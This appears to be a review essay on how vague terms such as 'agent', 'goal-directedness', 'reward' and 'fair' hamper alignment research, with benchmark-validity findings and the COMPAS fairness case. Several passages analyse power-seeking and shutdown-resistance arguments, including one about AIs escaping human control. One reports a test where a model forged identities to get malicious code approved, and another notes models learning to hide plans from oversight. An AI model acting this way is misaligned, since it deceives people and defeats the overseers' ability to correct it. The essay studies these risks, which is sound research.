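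Everitt and colleagues compared their measure experimentally with two simpler signs of persistence: whether a model rebuilds a tower after it falls, and how many times it measures a block when that is its only task. The eight models ranked in roughly the same order on both tests as on the main measure, apart from the Gemini models in the first test and Gemini 1.5 Flash in the second. This is some evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. But all three measures come from the same block world, and weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating a measurement, which could look like persistence. Everitt and colleagues say that hundreds of tasks across tens of domains would be needed to establish the property firmly.

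Xu and Rivera found that the classifiers' scores did not match John Wentworth's definition of coherence, which requires that some assignment of values to states explain all of a policy's moves. They took policies that had learned to drive a taxi in a simple game and changed 70 to 80 of each policy's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. This made the policies incoherent by Wentworth's definition, but the classifiers scored them about the same as before. Xu and Rivera took this as strong evidence that the classifiers were measuring something else, perhaps how often a policy stays where it is.

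They also considered that Wentworth's definition might be wrong, because ordinary training seemed to move a policy further from his ideal, though they doubted that this comparison was fair. They had no independent measure of how goal-directed a taxi policy was. Still, a taxi that drives in circles is unlikely to have the goal of delivering passengers, so the result is evidence against the classifiers whether or not Wentworth's definition is right.

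None of these studies applied both MacDermott's measure and Everitt's to the same language models. Researchers could try this in the block world, but they would first have to choose whether to record the blocks' true heights or the readings the model had seen. Judging by the mice, this choice could change how the models rank.

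## Is "agency" one property or several?

Almost everyone agrees that an agent pursues goals, but people disagree about what else it needs. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes four definitions in use in 2026. A textbook definition requires an agent to perceive its environment, make its own decisions and optimize networks. One from a research article requires it to complete tasks and communicate with other agents. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition requires a language model that directs its own process and use of tools. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven more, published between 1995 and 2024.

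A product can fit one of these definitions but not another. Suppose a program answers a shop's emails overnight. A language model sorts each email and drafts a reply, and then the program sends it. The program fits OpenAI's definition, because nobody supervises it. It doesn't fit Anthropic's, because a programmer fixed the steps in advance. If it never communicates with another agent, it doesn't fit the research article's definition either.

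### Five senses of "agent"

Russell and Norvig define an agent in their standard AI textbook as anything that we can view as sensing its environment and acting on it. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards by trial and error, similarly use the word for whatever turns observations into actions. A thermostat and a chatbot that turns messages into replies both fit the textbook definition.

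Philosophers of action usually reserve the word "agent" for those who act for reasons. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, contrasts raising your hand to greet someone with having it rise because a magnetic pulse stimulated your brain. On Elizabeth Anscombe's account, only the first is intentional, because you could answer the question "Why did you do that?" Wong complains that the textbook assumes without argument that AI systems are agents. The textbook defines "agent" so broadly that this assumption hardly needs an argument, but it would need one if readers inferred from it that these systems act for reasons.

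Some biologists and philosophers tie agency to life. An agent in their sense keeps itself separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own activity, and has goals that come from its need to stay alive. A bacterium swimming away from poison qualifies, though it couldn't answer Anscombe's "Why?" question. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) reports that Barandiaran and Almendros applied conditions like these to large language models and concluded that the models are not agents. Other uses in biology are looser. For example, *Mind Everywhere* counts any system that can promote its goals as an agent, including a social group.

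In law, an agent acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. A person buying their own lunch acts for a reason but isn't an agent in this sense. An estate agency selling a client's house is an agent, though philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions of its own. Fourie uses "legal agency" more widely, for the ability to create, change or end rights and duties by acting. A newborn is a legal person with rights but can't sign a contract, so legal agency in this sense requires more than being a legal person.

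AI companies generally use "agent" to mean a language model that uses tools in a loop, choosing each step based on the result of the previous one.

| Case | Textbook AI | Acts for reasons | Maintains itself | Acts for a principal | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal-strip thermostat | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Person buying their own lunch | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
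| Estate agency selling a client's house | Yes | Disputed | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| Chatbot without tools | Yes | Disputed | No | No | No |
| The same model with a browser and a credit card | Yes | Disputed | No | Disputed | Yes |

The industry and legal senses are especially easy to confuse. A model that books flights "on your behalf" sounds like a legal agent, such as an attorney, who owes clients a duty of loyalty. But Fourie classes the legal agency of individual non-humans as controversial, so a customer shouldn't assume that the model owes them any duty.

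### A profile instead of a yes or no

One response is to stop asking whether a system is an agent and describe it along several dimensions. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five:

- goal-directedness, which in its minimal form means seeking out certain states in many situations
- autonomy, or starting and running without someone's intervention
- efficacy, or affecting the world without someone else's help
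- planning
- intentionality, or acting for reasons

Dung treats goal-directedness as necessary for agency. A robot that chose its movements entirely at random could start moving on its own and knock things over, but Dung would not call it an agent, because it would have no goals to pursue.

Dung argues that a profile of scores on several dimensions is more informative than a yes-or-no answer and can still support simple comparisons. One system is more of an agent than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If each scores higher on some dimension, neither is more of an agent overall. Dung also allows a purely practical reading of the account, as an attempt to engineer a useful concept of agency.

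Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score AI systems from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions. Goal complexity rises as a system handles more subgoals, and generality rises with the range of tasks it can do. Efficacy depends on how much a system can change its surroundings and on whether those surroundings are simulated, physical, or reachable only through people. The table gives their 2025 scores for ChatGPT-3.5 and a Waymo self-driving car, and applies their scales to a leading language model of late 2026.

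| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2026 model, no tools | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2026 model with a browser and a credit card | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The newer model scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on goal complexity because it can reason through a complicated request before answering. With a browser and a payment card, it can also complete a booking and involve the user only if something goes wrong.

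The profile shows that the tools changed the model's autonomy and efficacy but not the complexity of the goals it can handle. If we only asked whether each system was an agent, we might answer "no" for the model without tools and "yes" for the model with them, and we would miss which properties had changed. The profile also shows that the car and the model with tools are both agents to a fairly high degree, though the car can do more physical damage and the model can do many more kinds of task.

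We can't rank those two by adding up their scores, because nothing makes a point of efficacy equal to a point of generality. A legislator who wants to require licences for AI agents would still have to decide which profiles require one. The scores also omit the system's goal. Fourie describes a test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. An equally capable model that openly sent the same maintainer a useful fix could have the same profile.

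The names for the dimensions of agency, such as "efficacy" and "generality", can be as ambiguous as "agent". Dung thinks language models without tools lack even minimal efficacy, since a person has to act on what they write, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 for efficacy because its answers can influence people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score generality by how many tasks a system has mastered, and Lassiter and Bent object that this measure leaves mastery undefined.

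Lassiter and Bent list four scales for autonomy alone. A spam filter that deletes messages without asking anyone would get the top rating on the OECD's scale, which measures only how far humans are involved. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, it would probably get 1 out of 5 because it does a single automated task. Morris and colleagues call the highest level of their scale, full autonomy, "agent", and most of today's AI agents wouldn't reach it.

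The choice of dimensions varies too. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, includes learning and coherence over time. Bent also wants minimum requirements for being an agent, as well as a profile. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities, including forming expectations and learning from the results. All of these accounts include goals in some form, but only Dung makes acting for reasons a separate dimension.

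### Three pillars

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes agency as a profile with three pillars: affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. It argues that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would eliminate most of that risk. Someone who knew only that a system was an agent would not know which pillar to work on. To make AI safer, the paper proposes a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own, which could only estimate how likely an answer is to be true.

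This argument depends on our being able to tell when a pillar is missing, and people disagree about that. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a language model trained only to predict human text has no goals, because it doesn't prefer one state of the world to another. Dung thinks such a model has at least the goal of predicting text accurately, since attributing this goal to it best predicts its behavior.

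Even if the model has no goals, someone could write a program that repeatedly asks it what an agent with a certain goal would do next and carries out the answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges this danger for its own Scientist AI and proposes using a second copy to block harmful requests. The model would still lack goal-directedness, but the model and program together would have all three pillars of agency.

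### Does agency depend on the observer's frame?

Whether we find an agent in that example depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The boundary is part of what Abel and colleagues call a frame. Their argument that agency always depends on the frame goes roughly as follows:

1. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal.
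2. Most systems have several reasonable boundaries. When someone uses a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the environment. We can also draw the boundary of an AI around its whole neural network or only the last few layers.
3. The source of an action depends on which causes we consider. In the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, for example, a different choice of variables can change whether we find an agent at all.
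4. Every system's behaviour fits some goal, as the twitching robot's did, so we need a rule to exclude trivial goals, such as a rock's "goal" of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
5. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes we count. A thermostat adapts if switching the heating on and off is enough, but not if it has to change the rule it follows.
6. Since agency consists of these four properties, it depends on the frame as well.

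Abel and colleagues say that their argument is philosophical and that they haven't given a formal proof. They also don't yet know how we should choose a frame.

The argument shows that some verdicts about agency change with the frame, but not that all do. A brick wall isn't an agent on any sensible choice of boundary, causes, goals and changes, and an adult human probably is one on all of them. Abel and colleagues also call these choices arbitrary, but there can be good reasons to pick one option over another. For example, if we want to know whether a flight-booking system could overspend, we have a good reason to put the credit card inside the boundary.

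A biologist could object to the second step. Abel and colleagues take most of their definition from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, but as Fourie explains, the usual biological version requires a system to create its own boundary instead of having an observer draw one. A cell does this by building its membrane, and what it needs to survive gives it a goal that no observer chose. A language model doesn't build its own boundary or get a goal from survival needs, so the case for frame-dependence seems stronger for AI than for bacteria.

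Dung offers a different reply, which also applies to machines. We may notice a system's goals only when we take the intentional stance, but the patterns we notice in its behaviour are real.

### Do findings about one kind of agent apply to another?

A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is rather than what interests us. Gold is the usual example, since a chemist who has studied one piece of pure gold knows a lot about every other piece. Jade is different, because jewellers sell two minerals under that name, and tests on one may tell us little about the other.

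Some people in AI safety think agency is more like jade. They compare it to personal identity as Derek Parfit understood it: once we know all the facts about how someone's body and mind continue over time, there is no deeper fact about whether they are the same person. Similarly, once we know how a system senses, plans and acts, there may be no deeper fact about whether it is an agent. On this view, treating agency as a natural kind encourages us to think, mistakenly, that a perfect utility maximizer is the real thing, and that people, animals and chatbots are imperfect versions that will become more like it as they improve.

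If agency is several properties, we can't assume that a finding about one sort of agent applies to the others. Bacteria avoid poison because natural selection favoured those that did. It doesn't follow that a flight-booking model will avoid being switched off, even though people call both agents.

One reply is that a natural kind only has to be useful in science, and agency is useful in biology. That may be true, but a concept can be useful in biology without being useful in AI. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) accepts that different fields may need different concepts of agency, and limits its argument to agents that model the world and compare possible actions.

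Chai and Railton give a better reply. They call their seven capacities a connected "functional kind" because together the capacities let a system pursue a goal as circumstances change. For example, a system that forms expectations can learn by comparing them with what happens. A sponge larva swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef, and a robot vacuum cleaner maps a room and starts when the floor is dusty. A grain of sand might follow the same path as the larva, but only because the current carried it.

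If the capacities usually occur together, finding some of them in a system is a reason to expect the rest. Some of them do occur together in living things. Dung notes that even bacteria have minimal goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy, which makes these dimensions less useful for comparing animals than for comparing machines. AI systems often have some of the capacities without the others. A chatbot without tools can write a detailed plan for the next six months, but it can't start on it by itself. Evidence about animals is therefore a poor guide to which capacities an AI will have.

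This doesn't refute the usual argument that AIs will try to preserve themselves, because that argument doesn't rely on a comparison with animals. The argument is that an AI with a goal, such as booking a flight, has a reason to stay on, since it can't book the flight if someone switches it off first. To apply this to a particular model, we need to know whether it keeps trying to book the flight, understands that being switched off would prevent it from doing so, and can do anything to avoid being switched off. We could find out all three without deciding whether the model is an agent.

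## How does ambiguity slow alignment research, and what is the evidence?

Ambiguous terms could slow alignment research in four ways. An argument may look valid only because a word changes meaning partway through. Researchers may give different measurements the same name and then be unable to combine their results. A name like "reward" may lead people to believe something that nobody has shown. And people who all say they work on "alignment" may be working against one another. The evidence is strongest for the problem of combining results.

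### From "agent" to "power-seeking"

A simple version of the argument that advanced AI will seek power goes like this:

1. Companies will build advanced AI agents, because customers will pay for AI that carries out long tasks by itself.
2. An agent is goal-directed.
3. A goal-directed system takes every worthwhile opportunity to bring about its goal.
4. Power, such as money, computers or protection from being switched off, gives a system more opportunities to bring about almost any goal.
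5. So advanced AI agents will seek power.

In the first premise, "agent" has its industry sense of a language model that uses tools in a loop. Companies already sell these, so the premise is easy to accept. The problem is "goal-directed", which must mean one thing for the second premise to be true and another for the third.

| Premise | If "goal-directed" means "tends to bring about some result" | If it means "maximizes expected utility" |
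|---|---|---|
| 2. An agent is goal-directed | True | Unsupported |
| 3. A goal-directed system takes every worthwhile opportunity | False | True |

A thermostat tends to keep a room warm, but it doesn't get up and shut the window. A maximizer that cared about the room's temperature would shut the window if it could, but nobody has shown that every AI product is a maximizer of this kind. (Since any behaviour maximizes some utility function, the utility here has to depend on the state of the world.)

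Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, discusses three reasons people give to expect goal-directed AI: it would be valuable, training may produce it by accident, and coherence arguments suggest that slightly goal-directed systems will become more so. Grace points out that these may be reasons to expect different kinds of goal-directedness, and perhaps not the kind that would make an AI try to control everything.

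Grace uses "pseudo-agent" for a machine that pushes towards a goal without maximizing utility. Real machines can only approximate a maximizer, so every real agent is a pseudo-agent, and what matters is how close it comes to maximizing. An ordinary thermostat is at one end of the range, one that also controls the windows is further along, and one that builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees is near the far end.

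Economic pressure may not push AI all the way to maximizing. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways, and they may want the same from AI. Coherence arguments give more support to maximizing, but an AI that tries to become more coherent may not succeed. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict in its preferences about oranges and pears, so it decides to like them equally. Its preferences still conflict, because it prefers apples to bananas, which it likes as much as oranges and pears, yet it also prefers pears to apples.

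Grace was criticizing her own outline of the argument, so her essay shows how easily someone could equivocate, but not that any particular author has.

A defender can repair the argument by dropping both disputed words. One of the best-known versions, by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, concerns systems with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness, according to the summary by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. A repaired argument along these lines might be:

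1. Companies will build some AIs that are highly capable, choose between long plans by predicting their results, and understand that people could retrain them or switch them off.
2. Training will give some of these AIs aims that nobody intended, and that they could achieve better with more time or resources.
3. These AIs will work out that escaping human control would get them more of both.
4. Nothing else they learned in training, and no precaution that people take, will reliably deter them from trying.
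5. So some advanced AIs will try to gain power that nobody meant them to have.

This version is only about *some* AIs, so it can be true even if many others are harmless pseudo-agents. Defenders often add that competition makes it hard to get everyone to hold back. Dung, for example, argues in another paper that collective action problems will lead someone to build an AI powerful enough to disempower humanity.

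The repaired argument is longer and gives critics more to attack. Grace notes that a player who cares most about winning their current timed chess game has no reason to spend game time gathering resources, so the second premise needs AIs with longer-term aims. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the leading mathematical results cited as evidence that AIs are likely to seek power. These are objections to predictions about AI, and redefining "agent" would not answer them.

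### Results that don't add up

Researchers have to define goal-directedness or harmlessness before they can measure it. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues call this work "conceptual rigor" in *Rigor in AI* (2025), and argue that a poor choice of concept makes a good measurement less likely.

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 reviewers read 445 papers that introduced benchmarks, the standard tests of language models, at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that 78.2% of the papers defined the property being tested, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. About 59% of the benchmarks therefore had either a contested definition or none. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures the property it is supposed to measure, and 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar properties.

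The reviewers singled out alignment benchmarks, which often test for contested properties like "harmlessness". They found that 61.2% of the benchmarks treated the property they measured as a combination of several. One benchmark of "agentic capabilities", for example, required a model both to recognize what the user wanted and to produce output in a set format, so a low score could come from a failure at either.

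*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) goes too far in concluding from such findings that many benchmarks are "largely useless". People can measure something usefully before they agree on its definition, as they did with temperature. Whether a definition is contested is also a matter of opinion. When two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement across all the questions averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

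A more direct test is whether benchmarks said to measure the same thing give similar results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured, and compared the resulting model rankings. The correlation they used is 1 if two rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For benchmarks of refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, correlations within a group were often close to zero or negative.

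For pairs of benchmarks, sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as being meant to measure the same concept. When Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks only by whether another language model scored them, sharing a concept no longer predicted similar rankings.

One widely used bias test includes questions such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy rankings on this test matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. Companies often report this accuracy score as their only measure of bias when they release a model, so a buyer could mistake better reasoning for less bias.

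Desai and colleagues had to group the benchmarks themselves because the creators' descriptions were often vague, so some of the weak correlations may come from their grouping. They also point out that a safety property may have several parts that don't rise and fall together, so two good tests of it could rank models differently.

These benchmarks mostly test chatbots for problems such as bias and for refusal, so we can learn little from them about "agency" or "goal-directedness". Uuk and colleagues come closer by examining 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to a loss of control, including agency, self-preservation and goal misgeneralization. Some studies covered several properties, which made 25 cases in all. For each case, three team members judged how well the study measured the property (construct validity), how much of the property it covered (content validity), and how far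 its findings would apply elsewhere (external validity).

| Rating | Construct validity | Content validity | External validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Proceed with caution | 15 | 24 | 24 |
| Insufficient | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Unclear concepts caused some of these doubts. Uuk and colleagues call goal misgeneralization "poorly defined" and say its definition seems to conflate several kinds of failure. The one study they assessed may have found random or inconsistent behaviour rather than a model pursuing the wrong goal. Studies of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, had a similar problem. A model can recognize a test because it understands that someone is testing it or because it saw the questions in training. The overall verdict on situational awareness ranged from "highly implausible" with strict raters to "weakly plausible" with lenient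 ones. For agency, it ranged from "speculative" to "highly plausible".

But the studies were rated higher on construct validity than on content or external validity. None got a "reasonable" rating for external validity, mostly because the tests were artificial, and a better definition of "agency" wouldn't make them realistic. A better definition could help with content validity, since we can't tell whether a study covers all of a property without knowing what the property includes. The models in these studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the ratings are better evidence about research methods than about what current models can do.

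Researchers' results can also be hard to compare for reasons unrelated to concepts. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, found no single broad safety protocol that developers had applied consistently to ten leading models. For example, companies differ in how many times testers may try to break a model's safeguards.

### Names that suggest too much

In reinforcement learning, a program gets a number, called the "reward", after each attempt at a task, and an algorithm then changes the program to make it more likely to do whatever got high numbers. The fact that these numbers shaped a program doesn't tell us what it will pursue after training. But the word "reward" suggests that the program wants the number, in which case a very capable program might try to seize control of whatever produces it.

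Alex Turner's *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024) lists this among many examples, including "agent", "optimal", "utility" and "power-seeking". Turner, who had earlier proved theorems about power-seeking, now thought much of the case for AI accidents rested on "subtle word games".

Turner takes the general point from an old memo about AI programmers who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. A programmer who does this assumes that the program understands, which is what they were supposed to show. The memo recommends using a meaningless name like G0034, then trying to convince people that G0034 does some part of understanding.

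Several people objected in the comments. One agreed that the names are misleading but denied that the case for risk depends on them. They discussed the researcher Ajeya Cotra's argument that the most straightforward way of developing advanced AI is likely to end in a loss of control. Turner said that without the word "reward", it would be harder to justify Cotra's guesses about which long-term goals an AI would learn. The commenter disagreed, saying that Cotra's argument would be just as good if we replaced "reward" with "thing that resulted in reinforcement".

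This is close to Chalmers's method of elimination. With "reward" banned, the two still disagreed about how well the argument supports its conclusion, so their dispute wasn't only about the word. The name may still have made the argument more persuasive to other readers than it should have been.

Another commenter suggested policing arguments instead of language. The commenter argued that people who correctly use "expectation" in statistics, where it means an average weighted by probability, shouldn't have to keep explaining that they don't mean anticipation. Turner answered that misleading language is some evidence of bad reasoning, but that he had only concluded people were confused after talking to them and finding mistakes that matched their words. He didn't say how many people he meant, and he was the only judge of their mistakes.

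Misleading names can also slow people down without causing mistakes. One commenter described keeping two meanings in mind whenever someone says a word like "optimizer": what the speaker probably means and what the commenter would mean by it. If the argument fails under either meaning, the commenter goes back and asks. The commenter can't concentrate enough to do this when tired. Asking the speaker for a typical example is easier, but it works badly with a written article, whose author may take days to answer.

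### Different aims under one name

Jha and colleagues give several examples of conflict between three aims that are all called "alignment": reliability, avoiding social harm and preventing an AI takeover. A developer might train a model so that its written reasoning never looks offensive or alarming. The model's output would then look closer to what the developer intended, but the model may have learned to hide its plans.

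Efforts to stop models from flattering users could have a similar effect. A model with better access to the facts can more easily tell a user that their scientific theory is wrong. But it may also learn more about its own situation, which would help it evade oversight if it were hostile.

These conflicts would remain even if everyone used three different words. Ambiguity adds a problem only when people don't notice that they want different things. Jha and colleagues give the example of the European Union's AI Act, which mentions alignment with human intent and requires tests of some models but doesn't distinguish the three meanings. An official worried about AIs copying themselves could end up with an audit for demographic bias, though Jha and colleagues don't report that this has happened.

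They do cite a 2025 study by Roytburg and Miller, who found that researchers in AI ethics and in AI safety mostly cite their own side. This shows that the two communities are fairly separate, but sharing the word "alignment" may not be the cause, since they also differ in their methods and in how likely they think an AI takeover is.

Jha and colleagues acknowledge that their paper has no data of its own, so the conflicts it describes between aims are, for now, plausible predictions. They reply that we need to distinguish the aims before anyone can measure these conflicts. They suggest asking, for example, how often training a model to make up fewer facts also makes it better at scheming. They also accept that some work, such as filtering training data, may help both to avoid social harm and to prevent a takeover, with little loss of reliability.

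LaCroix and colleagues describe a different problem, in which a word means one thing to researchers and another to everyone else. They use "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslighting", to mean benefiting from a word's familiar meaning while keeping the technical one to fall back on. For example, the public may take "aligned" to mean that an AI shares human values, when its developers mean only that it does well on a narrow substitute, such as a model of people's preferences. They also note that earlier programmers would have called some of what we now call misalignment a bug.

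The word "agent" can mislead people without anyone intending it. A researcher can use it in its textbook sense, a company can put it in an advertisement, and a journalist can then ask who is to blame when agents make mistakes. LaCroix and colleagues argue that such uses mislead policymakers and investors as well as the public. Their evidence is quotations from papers, product pages and headlines. They didn't ask readers what they understood, or trace how the wording affected funding decisions.

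Plain technical names can also mislead. LaCroix and colleagues describe "agentic" AI as a loop that generates text, calls tools and repeats until it meets a stopping condition, and they say its initiative is only apparent. That description may be accurate, but we can't predict from it whether the program will look for another way to pay when an airline rejects its credit card. Someone who hears that the program is "just a loop" may wrongly conclude that it won't.

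### Has anyone measured the delay?

None of these works measures how much time or progress ambiguity has cost alignment research. They are reviews of other people's studies, comparisons of test scores, arguments and individual cases. The only figure for lost time comes from Turner, who estimates in a reply to comments on *Dreams of AI alignment* that word games wasted about 3,000 hours of his life, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work. He doesn't explain how he got this figure, and it is hard to know what anyone would have achieved in that time with better words.

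Another commenter there blamed the word "optimization" for much of the slow progress of early alignment research. They thought it hid important questions, such as what feedback loop makes a quantity rise and whether the loop always has the same effect. That could be true, but early researchers had no highly capable AI to study, which might explain the slow progress just as well.

In the 2011 thread about satisficers, two people discovered after a short exchange that they were using one word for two kinds of agent. An ambiguous word may waste only a few minutes when people can question each other, but it could waste much more time when someone reads it in a paper and builds on it without asking what it means.

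### When loose terms help

Imprecise terms can also help research, especially before the facts are known. When the botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909, he deliberately didn't say what genes were made of. Many biologists later suspected protein. If they had put this into the definition, they would have had to change it when experiments in the 1940s and 1950s pointed to DNA. Because the definition left this open, people with different theories about genes could study inheritance together.

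The philosophers of biology Ingo Brigandt and Celso Neto have defended imprecise concepts. One of Brigandt's examples is "evolutionary novelty", a term for new traits such as feathers. Biologists disagree about exactly which traits count, but the term gives people who study fossils, embryos and genes the shared problem of explaining how such traits arise. Neto argues that the loosely defined concept of a "lineage" helps biologists use principles and methods from one area of biology in another.

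Decision theorists, philosophers and engineers have similarly all tried to explain "goal-directedness" in alignment research. An early definition could have left out something important. If everyone had agreed in 2019 that only systems with internal search are optimizers, and had then studied only those, they might have ignored the controllers that worried Demski, such as a heat-seeking missile that steers by a formula.

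A single precise measure can also be worse than a rough combination. Doctors judge a newborn's condition by the Apgar score, which adds up five signs, including heart rate and breathing. Desai and colleagues mention it as a composite whose parts need not correlate. Bean and colleagues also allow that a benchmark may need several measures of a concept if no single one is adequate.

Although LaCroix and colleagues criticize ambiguous terms, they regard ordinary polysemy as unavoidable and say that even a deliberate double meaning can help people explore a new subject through a familiar one. Turner says some of the names he complains about are useful, and mainly asks people to avoid them in their private thinking.

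The comparison with genes is limited, because geneticists who disagreed about what genes were made of could still cross red-eyed and white-eyed fruit flies, count the offspring, and agree on the results. Alignment researchers have no such agreed test for goal-directedness, and two of their measures can rank the same pair of mice in opposite orders. A loose term can still help them choose a problem, but they can't combine their results until they know which property each of them measured.

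The defenders of loose terms are therefore right about a sentence like "We should find out whether AI agents resist being switched off", because researchers can test several kinds of system without first deciding which ones are agents. But the critics are right when a conclusion depends on what "agent" means, as in "This product is an agent, so it will resist being switched off", and when someone averages two scores for "agency" or writes a law that applies only to agents.

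Turner finds it odd that people say they are worried about "goal-directed optimizers", aren't sure what those are, and plan to work on clearing up the confusion. Their plan seems sensible if they can describe the worry in other words, such as an AI that keeps finding ways around people's attempts to stop it. If they can't, they may be worried by the phrase itself.

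## What happened when contested terms were split or renamed?

Researchers outside alignment have also had trouble with ambiguous words. In 2016, a dispute over whether a computer program was "fair" led several groups of researchers to separate two meanings of the word and prove that the two usually conflict.

### Two meanings of "fair"

Many American courts use risk scores to help decide who should get bail or probation. One of these scores, COMPAS, predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Northpointe, the company that sold it, based the scores on 137 questions, such as whether one of the defendant's parents had ever gone to jail. None of the questions was about race.

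*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation by the news organization ProPublica, compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with records of new criminal charges over the next two years. It found that COMPAS made different mistakes about Black and white defendants.

| Mistake | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
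| High-risk label, among people who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Low-risk label, among people who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |

Northpointe replied that the score was racially neutral because its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) distinguishes the two standards. A score has *predictive parity* if the people it labels high risk are equally likely to reoffend, whichever group they belong to. It has *error rate balance* if people who don't reoffend are equally likely to be mislabeled high risk, and people who do reoffend are equally likely to be mislabeled low risk, again regardless of group. COMPAS roughly met the first standard but not the second. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right, because they were measuring different things.

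### Why a score can't usually meet both standards

Suppose two groups have 300 people each. In group A, 150 people (50%) will reoffend, and in group B, 90 people (30%) will. These percentages are the groups' *base rates*. In both groups, the score misses 30% of the reoffenders, and 60% of its high-risk labels are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 150 | 90 |
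| Reoffenders with a high-risk label | 105 | 63 |
| All high-risk labels | 175 | 105 |
| Mistaken high-risk labels | 70 | 42 |
| People who won't reoffend | 150 | 210 |
| False positive rate | 70/150 = 47% | 42/210 = 20% |

The *false positive rate* is the share of people who won't reoffend but get a high-risk label anyway. It is much higher in group A because that group has more high-risk labels, and so more mistaken ones, but fewer people who won't reoffend. Chouldechova gives the general formula:

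FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV is the share of high-risk labels that are correct, and FNR is the share of reoffenders who are not labeled high-risk. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must also differ.

If a new score gave only 30 mistaken high-risk labels in group A, the false positive rate there would fall to 20%. Then 105 of the group's 135 high-risk labels, or 78%, would be correct, compared with 60% in group B. The score would have error rate balance, but a high-risk label would mean something different in each group.

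In Chouldechova's data from Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so COMPAS could not have had both predictive parity and error rate balance.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that give probabilities. They considered three conditions. In each group, a score should match the actual rate of reoffending, so that about 15% of the people who score 15%, for example, reoffend. The average score of reoffenders should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of non-reoffenders. A score can meet all three conditions only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or reoffending can be predicted perfectly. The result applies to human judges as well as to computers.

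ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that four groups of researchers independently reached the same conclusion. Kleinberg had at first hoped to fix the problem.

### What the proofs left open

If we ban the word "fair", as Chalmers's method of elimination suggests, the two sides can agree about the numbers and the mathematics but may still disagree about which mistakes matter more. ProPublica quoted someone who said that a score might be unbiased from the point of view of the person passing sentence but biased from the defendant's. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately didn't recommend one standard over the other.

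The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes how philosophers have since defended both sides. Brian Hedden thinks fairness requires a score to mean the same thing for each group, and that no other statistical measure is necessary for fairness. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King think it requires caring equally about each group, and they treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a sign of unequal care.

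The choice between definitions of fairness has practical consequences. Chouldechova reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants. Accuracy rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants and stayed at 59% for white defendants. But Broward County officials told ProPublica that they had not changed how they used the scores.

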